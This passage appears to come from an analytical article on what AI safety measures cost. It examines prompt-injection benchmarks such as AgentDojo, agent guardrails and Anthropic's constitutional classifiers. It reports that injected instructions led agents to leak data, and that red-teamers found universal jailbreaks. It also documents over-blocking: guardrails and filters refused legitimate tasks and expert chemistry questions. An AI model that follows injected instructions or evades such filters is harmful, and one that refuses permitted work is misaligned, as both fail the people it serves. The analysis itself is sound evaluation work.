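Trace length is a less reliable guide. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that shorter safety traces give a better trade-off, but DirectRefusal had the shortest traces and did the most damage. A short trace that still considers the request may work better than a fixed sentence.

### Beyond small open models

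Most of these results come from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the effects may not carry over to larger ones. In Qwen3, thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers by 9 points at 1.7 billion parameters but by only 2 at 8 billion. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Reasoning models can evidently be highly safe, but a ranking of finished models doesn't show what their developers gave up to make them so.

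Sun and colleagues also applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The share of safe answers on one benchmark rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. They report no mathematics, programming or over-refusal scores for that model.

Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests on the leading commercial models, because the companies release neither the full traces nor the checkpoints from each stage of training. The companies themselves could score every checkpoint on harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and reasoning problems, and so find the stage at which performance on any of the three got worse.

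## Adding rules and guardrails to agents

A developer can also try to make an agent safer without retraining its model, either by adding safety rules to the agent's prompt or by adding a guardrail, a separate program that checks what the agent reads or does and can block it. The effect of either change is easier to isolate than a difference between two finished models, because the same model can run the same tasks with and without it. But a guardrail that blocks too much leaves tasks undone, just as an overcautious model does.

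### AgentDojo's three measures

Much of the evidence on guardrails comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether agents resist prompt injection. It simulates office, Slack, banking and travel software and includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 attacked cases. Short programs check the final state of the software to see whether the user and the attacker each got what they wanted. *AgentDojo* does not use a language model as judge because text planted to mislead the agent could mislead the judge too.

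The benchmark reports task completion without an attack (benign utility), task completion under attack (utility under attack) and the attack success rate. Each can mislead on its own. Benign utility doesn't measure how the agent behaves under attack, and a low attack success rate can just mean that the agent is weak. In 2024, attacks on Command R+ succeeded in 1% of cases, but the model completed only 25% of the user tasks.

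Debenedetti and colleagues' definition of utility under attack excludes cases with harmful side effects, which seems to make it a joint success rate, but later researchers do not always apply that condition. *Kairos* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-4.1 completed the user's task in 83.3% of attacked banking cases, while the attacker succeeded in 43.1%. These figures add up to 126.4%, so both happened in at least 26.4% of cases. To measure joint success, a developer has to check both outcomes in each case.

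The published error bars can also be too narrow. GPT-4o's benign utility was 69.0%, with a stated margin of 3.6 points. That margin would be right for 629 independent tasks, but there were only 97 different tasks, so the margin for new tasks of the same kind is about 9 points.

### What defences cost on AgentDojo

Some simple defences made GPT-4o both safer and more useful. Repeating the user's instructions after each tool call raised benign utility from 69.0% to 85.5% and cut attack success from about 58% to 28%. A tool filter, which makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text, cut attack success to 7.5% and slightly raised utility under attack. The filter works well when the user's task only requires reading and the attacker's goal requires sending or changing something. But in 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

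A detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged suspicious text did much worse. It cut attack success to 8%, but its false alarms helped reduce utility under attack from 50% to 21%.

Recent studies have found similar differences between defences. In the table, the GPT-4.1 results come from *Kairos* and the DeepSeek results from *AutoDojo* (2026). The others come from *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity and tests two versions of it, S1 and S2, as guards.

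| Agent | Defence | Attack success | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Injection detector | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | None | under 10% | 89.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | PIGuard filter | 0.0% | 54.4% | – |
| CT0 | None | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 | 42 of 64 |
| CT0 | S1 guard | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 | – |
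| CT0 | S2 guard | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 | – |
| CT0 | Fixed text patterns | 0 of 64 | – | 18 of 64 |

The DeepSeek results show why a guardrail can become less worthwhile as models improve. The agent already resisted more than 90% of the attacks, so the filter could lower attack success by less than 10 points, but it lowered task completion by 35 points.

How many tasks an agent loses depends heavily on the guardrail. The S2 guard stopped more attacks than the S1 guard and lost one task instead of ten. The test had only 32 tasks, so the S2 guard's true loss could be larger. Even if only one task changed outcome, the 95% interval would extend to a loss of about 9 percentage points.

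Letting a person approve restricted actions can recover some of the task completion that guardrails take away. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that restricts what an agent may do. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system reduced task completion by 13.9 points when it refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of them.

The best reported results still depend on which attacks the researchers tried. *APEX* (2026) reports no successful attacks on AgentDojo and high task completion for an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. PIGuard also stopped every attack in AgentDojo's fixed set, but attacks generated specifically to test it succeeded in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than the fixed attacks had achieved against the same agent with no defence.

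### Safety rules in the prompt

Agents can also cause harm when nobody is attacking them. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to forward confidential financial figures to the head of billing. The contact search returns an employee and an outside contractor with similar titles, and the agent sends the figures to the first match, the contractor.

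Chen and colleagues had a language model turn test cases from existing safety benchmarks into rules that begin with MUST or MUST NOT. They then repeatedly selected the rule that made the most remaining cases safe, and a person removed duplicates. This left 7 to 20 rules for each of 12 simulated environments. They added these rules to the agent's prompt. Rules as general as "MUST verify all data" did not work because they did not address the specific mistake.

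The method selects rules until they fix the unsafe cases they came from, so the researchers generated new cases to test how well the rules work elsewhere. In the email, health, travel and social media environments, an agent running GPT-4o-mini was still unsafe in 52% to 70% of the new cases even with all the rules applied, and one running GPT-5 was unsafe in 8% to 13%. These figures don't measure how much the rules helped, since some of the new cases would have been safe without them.

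Chen and colleagues needed harmless tasks to test whether the rules interfered with ordinary work. The benchmark that supplied these four environments had none, because every case contained an adversarial instruction or a trap. Stopping may be the right response to a trap, so an agent that completed fewer of those cases would not necessarily be doing less useful work.

GPT-4o-mini therefore wrote 25 harmless tasks for each environment. Each task had one correct course of action, was possible with the available tools and came with a list of expected actions. GPT-4 compared that list with the agent's tool calls and gave a pass or a fail, allowing a different route if it reached the same result. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed without and with the rules.

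| Model | Email | Health | Travel | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92 → 88 | 88 → 84 | 84 → 80 | 88 → 84 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 | 80 → 76 | 84 → 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 → 64 | 68 → 60 | 56 → 52 | 68 → 60 |

According to the paper's main text, the rules do not degrade performance on harmless tasks, but all 12 scores fell, by 5 points on average. Each score covers only 25 tasks, so failing one more task lowers it by 4 points, and no single score is evidence on its own. But if the rules had no effect, some of the 12 scores should have risen. The results are not independent, because the three models did the same tasks, but a small real loss is still more likely than none.

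The results don't establish that the rules are harmless to task completion. GPT-4o-mini passed 88 of the 100 tasks without the rules and 84 with them. Even if only four tasks changed outcome, the 95% interval would extend to a loss of nearly 8 percentage points, so the rules would fail a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

The drop in task completion may also be larger than 5 points in practice. The harmless tasks were deliberately unambiguous, and a rule about checking the recipient is unlikely to interfere when only one contact fits. Real requests are often vaguer. A fuller test would include permitted tasks that look risky, as AgentBoundary does, and separately record when the agent stopped to ask a question.

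### Forecasting what an action will do

Fixed rules cannot cover every situation, so some guardrails try to predict the consequences of each action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A language model acting as forecaster receives the agent's proposed action, the task history and the safety rules, then predicts the action's consequences and how risky they are.

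The researchers compared two ways of using the forecast. In the advisory version, the agent decides whether to request a forecast and how to use it. In the gated version, the guardrail checks each eligible action and blocks those it rates as too risky. The agent must then propose another action, which goes through the same check. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that contains people's names. An advisory forecast might recommend removing them, but the agent could publish the report anyway. A gate that detected the problem would block publication until the agent proposed a version without the names.

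Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with four models, each acting as its own forecaster. One of their two benchmarks, HarnessAudit, consists of office-style tasks with limits on which tools and information the agent may use. The table shows safety adherence and then task completion, each scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | No forecast | Advisory | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
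| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

With the gate, GPT-5.6-Terra's safety score rose by 5.78 points and its completion score fell by 4.66. Gemini's safety score rose less, but its completion score did not fall. Advisory forecasts lowered safety scores for two models, by 3.41 points for Qwen and 1.87 for GLM.

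The results table has no error bars, but repeated runs elsewhere in the paper give some idea of the noise. Qwen ran without forecasts three times, as the baseline for three different forecasters, and its safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8. GLM's 1.87-point loss could therefore be chance. Qwen's loss is more convincing because it recurred with the other two forecasters, at 5.9 and 4.8 points. If GPT-5.6-Terra's scores vary about as much as Qwen's, both of its changes under the gate are larger than rerunning the same tasks would usually produce.

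The other benchmark, IS-Bench, consists of simulated household tasks. Here the gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33%, while plain completion fell from 96% to 93%. The gate seemed to make both measures worse for GLM, with safe completion falling from 28% to 21% and plain completion from 99% to 94%.

In the household results, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for an advisory forecast, but its safe completion was 5.5 points lower than in the version without forecasts. Chance probably explains that difference, although having the forecasting tool available may have affected the agent. GLM's 7-point fall is not much larger, so it is weak evidence that the gate did harm.

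The gate was also expensive. It used 6.3 times as many tokens per task on HarnessAudit and 3.2 times as many on IS-Bench.

### Why many actions change and few improve

On HarnessAudit, agents changed their next action after 88% to 95% of advisory forecasts, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was only 0% to 20%. Zhao and colleagues calculated the two rates over different sets of events, so one can't be divided by the other, though the gap is clearly large.

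Part of the explanation is that most proposed actions were already safe, so changing them couldn't improve safety. The feedback may also encourage needless changes. In one recorded case, the forecast gave a risk of zero but still included an instruction to come up with a safer next action.

Forecasters also miss many of the actions that need changing. Suppose 5 of 100 actions are risky and a forecaster flags only one of them, with no false alarms. It is right about 96 actions but misses 80% of the risky ones. Zhao and colleagues found both high accuracy and poor detection in several models, and detection generally got worse for risks more than one step ahead.

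A forecast that misses a risk can do more damage than no forecast if the agent takes it as reassurance. In one run, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The forecast predicted no violations, the agent cited this as a reason to go ahead, and the evaluator then recorded a breach of the access rules. Such reassurance may be how advisory forecasts made Qwen less safe, though the agent might have filed the report anyway.

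Even a correct warning may not prevent harm if the agent can't act on it. In a household task, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and returned advice to switch the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the forecaster rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

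Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts to test how much their content mattered. When they replaced the gate's explanations with unrelated text but kept its risk judgments, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The explanations therefore seem to have helped the Qwen agent find an acceptable way to finish its task, while the blocking itself produced the safety gain. Gemini's safety and completion scores, however, both fell without the real explanations.

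Reversing the forecasts, so that the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky, gave Qwen its highest safety score, 90.1, but a completion score of 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. A guardrail that blocks the wrong actions can therefore look excellent if only safety is measured, presumably because the agent can do very little.

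Better information about an action's effects made Gemini considerably safer. The researchers ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result instead of predicting it. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with forecasts to 82.4, and its completion score rose slightly to 89.7. Qwen and GLM became no safer than with forecasts. An action that passes its own check can still set up a violation later in the task.

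### A guardrail with adjustable caution

Most guardrails have a threshold that a developer can tighten or loosen. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail with two settings, a risk budget and a quantile cutoff, and measures the effect of changing each.

The risk budget is the total number of points an agent may accumulate over a task. Rules assign points to each action, and a language model then adjusts them. Under the rules, reading a low-risk file adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points. Sending a message to an outside address counts as critical and adds at least 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 38.9 points, nearly twice the standard budget of 20. All steps share this budget, so a risky early step leaves less room for risk later.

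The quantile cutoff determines how heavily the guardrail weighs unlikely but serious outcomes. Before each step, the system generates 200 possible results of the proposed action and calculates the cost of each. With a cutoff of 0.95, it averages only about the worst 5%, giving slightly more weight to the very worst. If that average is below the remaining budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it has to try another, and after about three failed attempts the system ends the task with a standard safe reply.

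Suppose 190 of the 200 possible results cost 1 point and the other 10 cost 30, and that 10 points of the budget remain. The ordinary average is 2.5 points, which makes the action look acceptable. With a cutoff of 0.95, the estimate is about 27 points, so the guardrail rejects the action. With a cutoff of 0.5, the guardrail averages the worst half of the results, gets about 4.6 points and allows the action.

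Pan and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 with the cutoff at 0.95, and cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.99 with the budget at 20. For all four models, a larger budget or a lower cutoff increased task completion and reduced safety. Plotting safety against completion for each setting gives a trade-off curve, like the one from moving the threshold *t* in the earlier model of refusals. A better guardrail has a curve with higher safety at the same level of completion.

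The researchers call a budget of about 20 and a cutoff of about 0.95 a sweet point. Whether it suits a developer depends on how much harm they can tolerate. On Agent Security Bench, the test used to draw the curve, injected instructions still succeeded against GPT-5.2 42% of the time at this setting, down from 63%. A developer who could accept a success rate of at most 5% for these attacks would need a stricter setting or another guardrail.

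The main results on Agent Security Bench also use this setting, which may make them look a little too good. AgentDojo is a more independent test, with these results for GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 76.9% |
| Sentinel | 4.4% | 14.6% |
| GuardAgent | 1.4% | 50.0% |
| Pan and colleagues' guardrail | 1.4% | 76.4% |

GuardAgent and the new guardrail had almost the same attack success rate, so it is fair to compare their task completion. Task completion was 26 points higher with the new guardrail than with GuardAgent, and barely lower than with no defence. However, the new guardrail takes 2.3 times as much computation as an undefended agent.

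Pan and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 36.7% for their guardrail with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which they describe as the rate at which it wrongly flags harmless cases. But this figure is exactly 100% minus the task completion rate of 63.3%, and the same is true of every other defence in the comparison. Even the agent with no defence has a "false positive rate" of 43.3%, though it has no guardrail to flag anything. The figure therefore counts every unfinished task as a guardrail error. To measure over-blocking, a developer has to check which harmless actions the guardrail stopped.

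The guardrail's mistakes may reduce task completion more than they reduce safety. When the researchers corrupted 10% of its risk scores, attack success on Agent Security Bench rose by only 0.5 points, but task completion without an attack fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. They describe the method as robust to such errors, which fits the safety result better than the drop in task completion.

### Grading how bad the harm was

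An attack success rate treats every successful attack as equally bad, whether the agent saved an unwanted note or gave a stranger access to a confidential file. It also misses harm that the benchmark's programs don't check for. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, instead graded the worst thing the agent did in each run of AgentDojo's office tasks.

A program reads the record of the agent's tool calls and assigns a level from 0 to 6. The level depends on whether an action that served the attacker's goal could be undone, whether it affected anyone besides the user and whether it gave someone new access. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini with two defences. One marks the text returned by tools and tells the agent not to follow instructions in it. The other is the tool filter described above. Each defence is compared with its own set of undefended runs.

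| Worst outcome | No defence | Marked text | No defence | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no harm | 15 | 19 | 28 | 54 |
| 1: attempted but blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: reversible, affects only the user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: irreversible, affects only the user | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4: reaches someone else | 30 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 5: gives someone new access | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6: series of increasingly harmful actions | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
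| Total runs | 50 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| AgentDojo's attack success rate | 48% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

AgentDojo scored the tool filter as stopping every attack, but in one run the agent still sent information to an outside party through a tool the filter had left available. AgentDojo recorded that run as safe because it checked only for an email.

The filter still reduced harmful runs from 27 to 1. But a developer who relied on the 0% figure would have reported no leaks and had no reason to look for this one. With one leak in 55 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%.

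Marking the text cut attack success from 48% to 40%, but runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the attacks that got through became more dangerous. Four runs are too few to support this, because they would split at least as unevenly as three to one over 60% of the time by chance. If the difference were real, the defence would have prevented six level 4 runs and added two at levels 5 or 6, so it would do more harm than good only if a run at those higher levels were more than three times as bad as a level 4 run.

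The same study found no harmful actions by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, even without a defence. However, it ran only 25 undefended cases each for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so their true rates of harmful actions could be as high as 11%. It also covered only one kind of attack.

The program requires the attacker's goal and a specific target, such as an email address, which a developer won't always have. Owiredu-Ashley therefore had three language models grade 188 of the runs from a plain description of the agent's actions. Their grades agreed closely (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and each model gave the same level as the program in at least 86% of runs. But all three graded every level 6 run as level 4, because they graded the worst single action and didn't account for how the harm had built up.

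## Filtering dangerous requests with classifiers

Unlike the guardrails in the previous section, which check what an agent does, a safety classifier checks text. It is a model, separate from the one that answers users, that scores requests and answers for danger and blocks any that score too high. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from getting its Claude models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has published measurements for several versions, which show how each change affected resistance to attack, refusals of users' requests, and the amount of extra computing needed. The extra computing matters because the classifier has to check every conversation, including the vast majority that are harmless, and a developer may decide against one that costs too much to run.

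### From written rules to a trained filter

The first version, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of forbidden and allowed subjects. In the rules on chemical weapons, acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, while common medicines, school chemistry and the chemistry of baking are allowed. The developers turn this list into a filter in five steps:

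1. A language model with no training in refusing harmful requests writes requests on every subject in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automatic rewriting adds translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known attacks.
4. The developers add harmless examples collected from contractors.
5. They train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge answers.

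After each token, the answer classifier produces a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer immediately. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but the system cannot take back text it has already shown. In one test, 1.17% of attack attempts produced some harmful information before the system stopped the answer.

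Adding training examples based on the list of allowed subjects improved the filter's robustness to attacks by more than 40%. The researchers had fixed a limit on false positives, and a filter that recognises harmless requests more reliably can be stricter without exceeding that limit.

### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives. For example, the filter could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Yang and colleagues proposed the reverse, which is to cap the rate of unsafe actions. Capping refusals protects ordinary users but sets no limit on the rate of missed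 attacks. That is a surprising choice for requests about weapons, where a single missed attack could matter most.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used explicit weights instead of limits. Their classifiers detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised

weighted error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weights)

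with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks. A one-point rise in ordinary false positives therefore counted as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. The researchers' reason was that attacks are rare and ordinary requests are not.

The researchers gave a weight of only 2 to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. The data used to choose the threshold included no such questions, so they had no influence on it. The chosen classifier wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, and it missed 8.6% of plain attacks. Security professionals would therefore trigger the filter far more often than other users.

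Anthropic deliberately accepts that a cautious threshold will block some harmless and low-risk requests. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and it later made this margin larger for its Claude Fable 5 model.

### The first version

In 2024, Anthropic paid outsiders up to $15,000 to attack a prototype filter, a practice called red teaming. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most or all forbidden questions in some field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions about weapons. None of the methods in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the test did not show that a usable filter could withstand determined attackers.

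Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of allowed subjects, added training data, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller model for the classifiers. The false positive rate on Claude.ai fell to about 1.74% with rules covering the same range of weapons. On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, the new filter also let fewer attacks through than the prototype, which had let 0.5% through. However, the red-teamers had designed those prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the new filter.

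The best-known results come from a narrower filter that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this filter cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and compute rose by 23.7%. The researchers also tested three versions of a filter that used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions instead of special training. All three caught fewer attacks, refused more ordinary conversations and used more compute than the trained filter.

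Anthropic describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance. The rise was 0.38% of 5,000 conversations, or 19, and a filter can add refusals but not remove them. If Anthropic compared the same answers with and without the filter, 19 conversations changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. Under McNemar's test, that would be very strong evidence of an effect. Anthropic instead put a separate error bar on each overall refusal rate.

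The size of the increase remains uncertain. Nineteen extra refusals in 5,000 conversations give a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The filter would therefore narrowly fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.5 points, the limit the researchers applied to the longer WildChat conversations.

The 4.4% figure is also a poor guide to how well the system would resist attackers who can adapt. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood the attacks for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. A real attacker would lack the automatic grader that showed participants when they had succeeded.

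### What the average hid

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often the chemical-weapons filter blocked requests about chemistry. The first two rows below show the refusals that the filter added to the model's own, and the other two show false positive rates on exam questions.

| Requests | Blocked by the filter |
|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations (sample) | 0.38% |
| WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
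| General chemistry questions (MMLU) | 1.50% |
| Expert chemistry questions (GPQA) | 26.05% |

The filter added about nine times as many refusals to chemistry conversations as to conversations in general, and it blocked more than a quarter of the expert questions. The overall rate can stay low because it is an average weighted by how common each kind of request is:

overall rate = Σ(share of traffic × rate for that kind of request)

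Suppose 1% of conversations involve expert chemistry, and the filter blocks 26% of those but only 0.12% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.01 × 26% + 0.99 × 0.12% ≈ 0.38%, which matches the measured figure. These shares are invented, but they show that an increase of 0.38 points could make the system nearly unusable for one small group while hardly affecting anyone else.

Under the earlier threshold model of refusals, moving the threshold would not solve this. The two exam results would be expected if harmless expert questions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than general ones. The developer would have to raise the threshold by those same 1.5 standard deviations to bring false positives on expert questions down to 1.5%. A filter that had been missing 5% of attacks would then miss about 45%.

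A better solution is a classifier that can distinguish expert chemistry from weapons work. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. When they held robustness constant instead, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless questions from both exams. They take this as a sign that false positives on difficult questions come from the classifier's limited knowledge and will decline as models improve. However, they held robustness at only 20%, apparently the share of attacks caught, so the benefit is unclear at the much higher detection rates a real filter needs. Larger classifiers also use more compute.

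Sharma and colleagues recommend separate regression tests because a new filter can score better on average while becoming much weaker against one kind of attack.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The next version had to use less compute and catch attacks that the original had missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes.

The original filter used one classifier for requests and another for answers. But an answer that looks harmless by itself can be dangerous as a reply to a particular request, so the researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This made the filter more robust but increased its compute by 50%, because a larger model had to read the answers.

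To reduce the compute required, they put a smaller classifier in front. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the stronger classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm by the small classifier uses some extra compute but does not lead to a refusal, so its threshold for flagging an exchange can be set very low.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by fixed weights and adds the results to get a danger score, which it smooths over several tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier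 with 4 billion parameters.

If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a month of traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The second check therefore cleared over 99% of the escalated exchanges. If the system had refused every exchange the probe escalated, refusals would have been about 110 times as common.

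A simple formula accounts for most of the saving:

compute ≈ cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second check

Suppose that running the stronger classifier on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute. The small classifier took about a third as much and escalated about 10% of exchanges to the stronger one, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and escalated about 5.5%, so the total falls to about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step.

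Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit at Google DeepMind. Their system relies on a probe when the probe's score is clearly low or clearly high, and sends only the cases in between to a larger model. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

### Which steps improved several measures

The table compares Anthropic's four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

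| Design | Compute (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design did better than the original on all three measures, a Pareto improvement, but the individual steps had mixed results. Reading both sides of the exchange lowered the vulnerability rate and refusals but increased compute. Adding the small classifier cut compute by a factor of 5.4 and left the other two measures almost unchanged. Much of that saving came from a newer underlying model and more efficient software, which cut the stronger classifier's compute by a factor of three. The probe cut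 compute again and had the lowest vulnerability rate, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. The probe may not have caused that rise, since the measurements come from different periods and the last two designs protected different Claude models.

The headline claim that compute fell by a factor of 40 is based on comparing the final design with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the original pair, compute fell by a factor of about 29. The final design would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers.

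The red-teaming results are less certain than the compute figures because they rest on so few vulnerabilities. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries against the final design and five in 569,000 against its predecessor. If the two were equally robust, the final design would do at least this well about half the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer designs are better than the original. The three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the original. If queries were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, but one attacker's variations on the same idea are not independent. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through, so the attackers did not face the same task each time.

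Red teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the official programme also found none for its predecessor, but experts working outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether red teaming finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends on who is attacking and for how long.

A more controlled comparison supports using the probe. Cunningham and colleagues tested several filters on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, after setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe and the strong classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than the small and strong classifiers did together. The probe and the strong classifier tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. The researchers chose the combination's weights using the same attacks,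 which may slightly exaggerate its advantage, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

### What refusals on live traffic can show

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version, but the two figures were measured differently. The 2025 figure, a 0.38-point increase, came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and a filter for chemical weapons only. The new figure is the share of all queries in a month that a filter with different rules flagged. In the four-way comparison, where the measurements are more alike, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about a third.

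Anthropic obtained the 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment, in which the new filter scores real traffic without acting on its decisions. This is a good way to estimate how often a filter will interrupt users before it affects any of them. It also avoids relying on public test sets, which may not resemble a product's traffic. For example, the researchers set the thresholds of the original pair and the exchange classifier so that both refused 0.1% of WildChat, but on live traffic one refused almost twice as much as the other.

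A refusal rate of 0.05% does not show how many refusals were mistakes. At that rate, a filter blocks 50 of every 100,000 queries. If 1 of the 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the filter catches it, 49 of the blocked queries are harmless. If 40 are real attempts and the filter catches them all, 10 are harmless. Someone would have to review a sample of blocked queries to tell these cases apart. Anthropic's summary calls 0.05% the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries.

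A rate per query also understates how many people the filter affects. If refusals were spread evenly, someone who sent 100 queries would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal. But refusals are likely to be concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects, who may see many while most users see none. If those people switch to another company's model, the refusal rate falls even though the filter has not improved.

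Anthropic measured attack resistance on requests about weapons, and refusals on traffic that was mostly about other things. A crude filter that blocked every mention of dangerous pathogens could do well on both measures, because few users mention them. The evaluation also needs to measure refusals of legitimate requests close to the forbidden subjects, where the 2025 filter had its highest false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even when all of them refused the same share of WildChat. They give no figure for this difference, or for scientific requests to the finished system.

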